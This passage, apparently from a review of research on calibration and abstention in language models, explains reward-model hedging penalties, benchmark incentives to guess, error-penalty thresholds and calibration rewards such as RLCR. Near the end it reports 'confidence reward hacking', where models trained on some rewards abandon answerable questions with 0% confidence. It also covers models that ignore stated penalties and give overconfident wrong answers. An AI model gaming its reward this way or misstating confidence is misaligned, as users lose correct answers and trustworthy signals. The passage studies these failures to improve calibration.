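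Fein and colleagues removed most of this penalty without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a "hedging" direction. They subtracted that direction from the activations for new replies before computing the score. The average penalty fell below 2 points for every recent model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Skywork rose from 46.3% to 73.0% on MMLU.

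The same method was less reliable for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading Skywork model. In that model, the direction evidently carried useful information as well as bias.

Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models. They didn't train a language model on the scores corrected for hedging, so they can't say whether it would start hedging again or whether it would hedge on the answers that warrant it. The five reward models are all public, and companies may use different ones for their own assistants.

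### When a hedge helps the reader

Raters have good reason to dislike some hedges. Fein and colleagues hold that an unhedged correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged one. They object to reward models that score a hedged correct answer below a wrong one, or penalise a hedge when the answer is wrong.

Hedging every reply is useless because it doesn't tell the reader which answers to check. Zhou and colleagues built a game in which players earned 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and got 0 for choosing to look it up. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a player who always relies on it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per question, while a player who looks everything up because every reply begins with "I'm not sure" gets 0.

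In the game, people answered 50 questions about obscure capital cities with help from an imaginary assistant called Marvin. When Marvin's wording matched whether it was correct, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Two other groups saw five misleading replies among the first 20. Anyone who followed the wording would have made the right choice on 15 of those 20, or 75%.

| Marvin's misleading replies | First 20 questions | Last 30, with accurate wording |
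|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Unnecessary hedges did more damage at first, but the damage from false confidence lasted longer. The groups had only 25 people each, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference in recovery.

Mild hedges are also ambiguous. In the earlier test, 44% of people relied on an answer that began "I think it's", compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A numerical confidence level would be clearer, but only if the reader sees it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of 50 questions and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply says "The answer is X", readers have no warning of the 15 errors. Correcting a model's confidence scores, as PPO-M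 and PPO-C do, may therefore leave its prose as misleading as before.

More hedges are not necessarily an improvement. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that existing research doesn't separate performed hesitancy from genuine signs of doubt. Hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so a developer who corrects a reward model needs to check which answers contain hedges as well as how many hedges there are.

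## Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Like human raters, a test with an answer key can encourage overconfident answers. If it counts only right answers, a model that guesses will usually outscore one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, partly blame such tests for the persistence of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

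In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

Part of the problem starts in pre-training, before anyone scores the model's answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that predicts its training text well would still produce falsehoods, even if that text contained none. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones that appear in its training text.

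Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items that have appeared only once, here 20%. If users ask about the same mix of people, about 20% of their questions concern birthdays the model has never read, and a made-up date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The share of facts that appear exactly once is therefore, apart from small corrections, a lower limit on the error rate. The one-off facts are used only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model doesn't necessarily get them wrong.

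This is a special case of a result that compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take any language model and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then test this method on an equal mix of true statements from the training text and random false ones. If it sorts a share m of them wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

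error rate when writing ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the cut-off. For a birthday the model has never read, sorting is little better than tossing a coin, so m is close to 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If δ is small, the error rate is therefore close to 100%.

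Pre-training tends to keep δ small, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns how often a model writes particular statements, not the confidence it states in them. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a terrible predictor of ordinary text. An assistant doesn't have to predict text well, so later training can teach it to abstain instead of inventing dates. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception.

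Facts that appear only once in training don't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and papers, although most real references appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount letters, probably because they process tokens rather than letters. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three.

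### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05. Even when the model is very unsure, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining never gives the highest expected score.

The effect shows up in the scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure:

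| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only about 0.08 points per wrong answer would make the two models tie, and any larger penalty would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

When GPT-5-mini abstained, it was rarely withholding a correct answer. Told never to abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It answered about 62% more of the questions than before, but only about one in eleven of those extra answers added to its score. Under the same instruction, o4-mini was slightly less accurate, with 20.2% right.

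Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some false statements gets 5 or 6.

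Reporting calibration next to accuracy doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is scored on both, but a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The study shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much guessing they cause. Measuring that would require developing otherwise identical models for tests with and without a penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is evidence that the pressure to guess has limits, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA when allowed to abstain.

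### When a guess is worth the risk

Penalising errors changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then has this expected score:

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This value is the threshold, t.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right | Better choice |
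|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and none for an error. If t is 0.75, an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 on average, less than the 0.75 for abstaining.

A test with a single confidence threshold checks only whether a model puts each answer on the correct side of it. With t at 0.75, confidences of 76% and 99% lead to the same decision and the same score. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score in effect average over many thresholds, so they also reward getting the exact probability right.

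AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is one of the tests that penalise wrong answers. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on it in spring 2026, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. The hallucination rate must be a share of the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. On that reading, it answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%. If a correct answer earned one point and an abstention earned none, its average score would be about 0.19 with one point deducted for each wrong answer and about −0.57 with three deducted. Anyone for whom errors are as harmful as the larger penalty implies would be better off with a model that always abstained, despite GPT-5.5's record accuracy.

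No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students adapt to an exam's marking rules.

### Answering twice and comparing

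To find out which scoring rules would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it kept the first answer; otherwise it abstained. This check would catch DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays but not a wrong answer that a model repeats.

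The table shows average scores without and with the check.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

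Accuracy, shown in the first column, fell for all four models. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro imply that its errors fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. It lost roughly one right answer for every two errors it avoided. This improves the total score if each error is penalized by more than about half the credit for a right answer, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy counts it as a ten-point loss.

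With the rule stated, the check raised every score in the table, but the gains at L = 0 come from a different procedure. The rule there told the models never to abstain, so when a model's two answers disagreed, the researchers had it pick the better one. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore reflects the small benefit of choosing between two attempts, not the effect of abstaining. The check also raised scores at L = 1 when nobody had told the models about the penalty. The reward for abstaining comes mostly from the penalty itself, and stating the penalty lets the same system switch to guessing when wrong answers aren't penalized.

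The models responded to the stated rule. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and the models generally abstained more as the threshold went up. But they still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

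In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response to penalties. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K, the science test GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. The models could either answer and state their confidence or abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Neither the abstention rate nor the stated confidence changed much as the penalty grew.

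The models' stated confidence was often low enough to justify abstaining. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain followed the threshold rule, given its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues then enforced the rule by discarding every answer whose confidence fell below the threshold. With scores divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, because many of their wrong answers came with very high confidence.

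The prompt's wording may have discouraged abstention. It explained the scoring and then told the model to provide its best answer. A second version told the model to abstain if it wasn't confident enough. This had almost no effect, but that version also asked for the best answer first. Neither version gave the confidence threshold for answering, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

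Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same in 11 models with penalties of 1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question.

Some models do abstain a great deal, but that doesn't mean they are following the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording around it. He tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, on short factual questions. The prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and half of them also included a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

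| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention or left it unchanged, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it. A rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line. Someone who tested only one threshold with the extra line could easily have mistaken these models for cautious ones.

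Moon also looked at decisions on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9 unless its belief about the answer has changed. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model broke it on 40%.

The models' uncertainty about their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In a further test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the problem was abstract, with no question or answer. Two of the 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question included, yet raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

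Moon's main results come from small models, and the four larger systems that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. Even so, we can't tell whether a model is following a rule just from how often it abstains.

### Confidence without a reliable threshold

Models can use confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's confidence in its choice, then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth option. Across four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, low confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than the other explanations they tested, such as the question's topic.

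To test for cause and effect, they altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it processed each question. They found a "confidence" direction by comparing 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with 25 where the preference was weak, the same way Fein and colleagues found their hedging direction. Adding the confidence direction made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

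In the prompt with the fifth option, the researchers strongly encouraged models to abstain, warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. A Llama model still abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly often when encouraged to.

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt gave a threshold. Models abstained more as it rose, but they were still far from following it. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. If one of the four options must be right, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule would never abstain at that threshold.

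These findings are compatible with the flat abstention rates found elsewhere, because confidence can affect which questions a model declines even if the stated penalty hardly affects how many.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get better decisions from models through prompts alone. They asked models for their confidence, gave them five principles about truthfulness and humility, and told them they would score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p, the chance of being right, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must be greater than 0.4. When a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

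These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. The last column applies the payoffs to every row, although only the *I-CALM* prompt included them.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| *I-CALM* prompt | 56% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
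| Answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 0.37 |

The *I-CALM* prompt greatly reduced wrong answers compared with the question alone, and its abstentions caught 64% of the errors while keeping 81% of the right answers. But abstaining every time would have earned 0.40, more than the model earned when told the payoffs. The plain instruction did better by this measure because it made the model much more cautious, but it also withheld more than half of the model's right answers. Zong and colleagues used the announced payoff to encourage abstention, not as a score to maximise. Across three models, their prompt separated errors from right answers better on average than the strongest alternative that answered equally many questions.

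A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did with stated confidence. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "correct", and adjusted that probability using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the models with the extra line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. The external method scored higher overall at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75. When he fitted the adjustment on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the external method scored worse at 0.75 than abstaining every time. The method therefore needs known answers to questions much like the ones users will ask.

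Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated rules have another limit, because users rarely give a confidence threshold. A patient asking about a dose, for example, doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for errors. Even a model that followed every stated penalty would need the developer to supply one when the user doesn't, either in hidden instructions or through training.

### Training with the penalty

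Mohamadi and colleagues penalize wrong answers during training, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They replace the usual correctness reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and they deduct from the reward if the reply is in the wrong format. They trained with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Take the earlier example of eight replies with two right, and let one of the other six be "I don't know". These are the differences from the group average:

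| Reply | L = 0 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.375 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.375 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.625 |

Training discourages the abstention as much as the errors when wrong answers carry no penalty, but encourages it when the penalty is 1. In general, with a penalty of L, "I don't know" scores above average whenever the share of right answers among the attempts is below L/(1 + L), so the threshold rule follows from the reward even if no one states it.

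Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model got 84% right and about 15% wrong, and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, so it got at most 3% wrong. Most of the abstentions were on the harder puzzles.

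High penalties can make training unstable. With a penalty of 10, the model at one stage abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles before dropping back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. This is probably because a model makes many errors early in training, when the quickest way to improve its score is to abstain on everything. If it stops attempting puzzles, it never produces the right answers that would teach it to solve them.

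The method also worked on competition mathematics with the larger Qwen3.5-4B. The last two columns show each version's score, calculated from its rates of right and wrong answers.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

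A training penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. The version trained with a penalty of 10 lost about three right answers for every error it avoided, compared with the version trained without a penalty. That is reasonable if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but excessive for homework help.

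Abstentions can also be used to decide which problems need more attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the version with the highest training penalty and, if it abstained, to versions with successively lower penalties. This method answered 90.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Sampling 16 answers from the version without a penalty and taking the most common one gave 91.05%. The first method needed only about a tenth as many attempts because it made extra ones only when a more cautious version had abstained.

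A single model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt would be simpler. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty during training and stating it in each prompt. The model did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained versions. It also did slightly worse overall than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties. It seems to have learned mostly how to behave at that average.

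Moon had similar trouble when he trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when he also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered 93% of the questions. In a single run, Qwen2.5-7B did better, beating constant abstention at 0.75, a threshold also absent from its training. The failure may therefore be specific to OLMo or to the way he trained it.

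## Rewards that score the model's stated confidence

A single model trained with several error penalties barely adjusts to each, and training a separate model for every penalty is impractical. Another approach is to train one model to state an accurate probability that each answer is correct, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. Someone checking a dose could ignore any answer below 99%, while someone solving a crossword could accept one at 40%.

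Damani and colleagues train models this way with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The first term is the usual correctness reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score of that one answer. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence, 0.84 at 60% and 0 at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns −1, −0.36 and 0 at the same three levels.

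### Why the best confidence is the true probability

If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

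| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be right | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 60% likely to be right | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 60% likely to be right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 50% likely to be right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Certain to be wrong | 0 | 0 |

A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but gets no reward, while an honest attempt with any chance of being right gets some reward on average.

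The square in the formula is what makes an intermediate confidence the best one, which the linear PPO-C reward could not do.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The proof describes the best possible reply but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. To test whether it does, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The main test used 1,000 other questions with both paragraphs present. The researchers also tested the model on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

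| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

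After training with the correctness reward, the model's accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% on both sets of tasks, as they would if the model were certain of almost every answer. The published histogram for HotpotQA supports this, since nearly all the confidences are between 90% and 100%.

The correctness reward worsened ECE only outside the training task. The same happened when the researchers trained on mathematics instead. ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere. The paper's statement that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is therefore too broad when calibration is measured by ECE.

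RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA does not show how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering average confidence to match average accuracy, and a smaller part came from separating right answers from wrong ones.

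Across unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidence varied much less than its accuracy. The model got 12.1% right on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91.3% right on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.30. It must therefore have been mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, with average confidence of roughly 46% and 61%. The correctness-trained model had a much better ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because it was always certain and was right 91% of the time. Its AUROC there was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

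Both trained models named the wrong person when a SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correctness-trained model stated 100% confidence in its answer, while the RLCR model wrote that the name it had given was not well known in oceanography and stated 25%.

The reward improved calibration more than asking for an analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. A developer who needs short replies could therefore omit the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

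On HotpotQA, RLCR improved calibration more in OLMo 2 7B than in the newer Qwen3-8B. Using RLCR instead of the correctness reward lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo and from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen. With RLCR, both models had an AUROC of just 0.58.

### Contradictory answers and a costly warm-up

RLCR scores each reply separately, but it still made the confidences of different replies more consistent with one another. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding up a model's average confidences in different answers. For HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than after training with the correctness reward. The model could still give high confidence to two answers that can't both be right.

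When the model analyzed the same answer several times, it usually stated similar confidence each time. Its confidence varied more across complete replies to the same question, which could reach different answers through different reasoning. This is the expected pattern if stated confidence depends more on the answer than on sampling randomness.

For mathematics, the written analyses tended to be generic, so the researchers tried to improve them. Before reinforcement learning began, they had DeepSeek-R1 write analyses of 500 of the model's own solutions and trained the model to imitate those analyses. This supervised warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. But accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% before any training.

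The model had forgotten less than that drop suggests. In many replies it reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it not to do this on questions outside mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%. The change also made calibration slightly worse, with ECE on those tasks rising from 0.18 to 0.21.

### When a wrong answer earns more

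The Brier score is only one proper scoring rule. Another is the log score, which is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Adding it to the correctness reward also makes p the best confidence for any given answer, but it no longer makes the likeliest answer the best choice. With q equal to p, the expected reward is:

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.600 − 0.306 − 0.367 = −0.073. A reply that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns log 1 = 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward for giving up on a question it would probably answer correctly.

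Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). They calculate that, with this reward, an attempt earns more on average than an answer certain to be wrong only if the attempt has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

They also work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let a right answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q). Their first condition concerns how these change with confidence:

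f′(q) = (1 − q) · w(q) and g′(q) = −q · w(q)

Here w can be any function that never goes below zero. The slope of the expected reward is then p(1 − q)w(q) − (1 − p)q·w(q) = (p − q)w(q). This slope is never negative when q is below p and never positive when q is above p, so no stated confidence earns a higher expected reward than p.

The second condition is that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. Since f can only rise with confidence and g can only fall, the same is then true at every confidence. The best expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p) in p, so a better chance of being right can never reduce that reward.

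RLCR only just meets the second condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier score violates the condition, since a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being right, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5.

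These rewards are closely related to error penalties. Suppose a model takes Kalai and colleagues' test at every threshold t from 0 to 1, answering when its confidence q is above t and abstaining otherwise. Averaging its scores with weight 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from fixed bonuses.

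Their experiments show that the danger is real. This is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, after training with different rewards:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
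| Correctness plus log score at 19% weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the double Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. The model sometimes answered only "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. It could often have answered these questions correctly, so abstaining was less sensible than it can look.

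The damage depended heavily on the questions. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with either the double Brier score or the full log score, compared with 39% to 53% with the correctness reward. On HotpotQA with the relevant paragraphs left in, neither score did much harm. Damani and colleagues had also seen no collapse with the log score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. The log score did lead to collapse in a simple guessing game with five options, where no prediction was likely to be right. The model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. A developer who tested only on easier questions could miss the problem.

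Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good training. One reward that met them still cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Such rewards can also penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues designed a range of them and found that the trained models generally leaned towards whichever the reward penalised less.

### Starting from a narrow range of confidences

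A reward can change only what a model sometimes does, and most models rarely state low confidence before this training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the replies included a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

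Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and it states 90% confidence in 98 of 100 replies and 30% in the other two. Leaving out any reward for correctness, the expected reward is −0.57 for stating 90% and −0.21 for stating 30%, and the average is −0.563. The strength of the push towards 30% is the probability of stating 30% multiplied by that value's advantage over the average reward, or 0.02 × (−0.21 + 0.563) ≈ 0.007. If the model stated both values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, almost 13 times as strong. The model therefore shifts towards the better value very slowly at first, since it rarely states it.

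Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC, and the model kept using only a few different confidence levels for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The same narrow range would explain why confidence under RLCR differed so little between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA.

Wang, Luo and colleagues add a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set the target confidence for each reply halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for a right reply and 20% for a wrong one. The average target matches the 40% success rate, but the model also learns to distinguish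 right replies from wrong ones.

Most of these targets are at the extremes, because the model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time. The researchers therefore select the same number of replies for each target value. The model learns what confidence to state from all of these replies but imitates the reasoning only in the correct ones.

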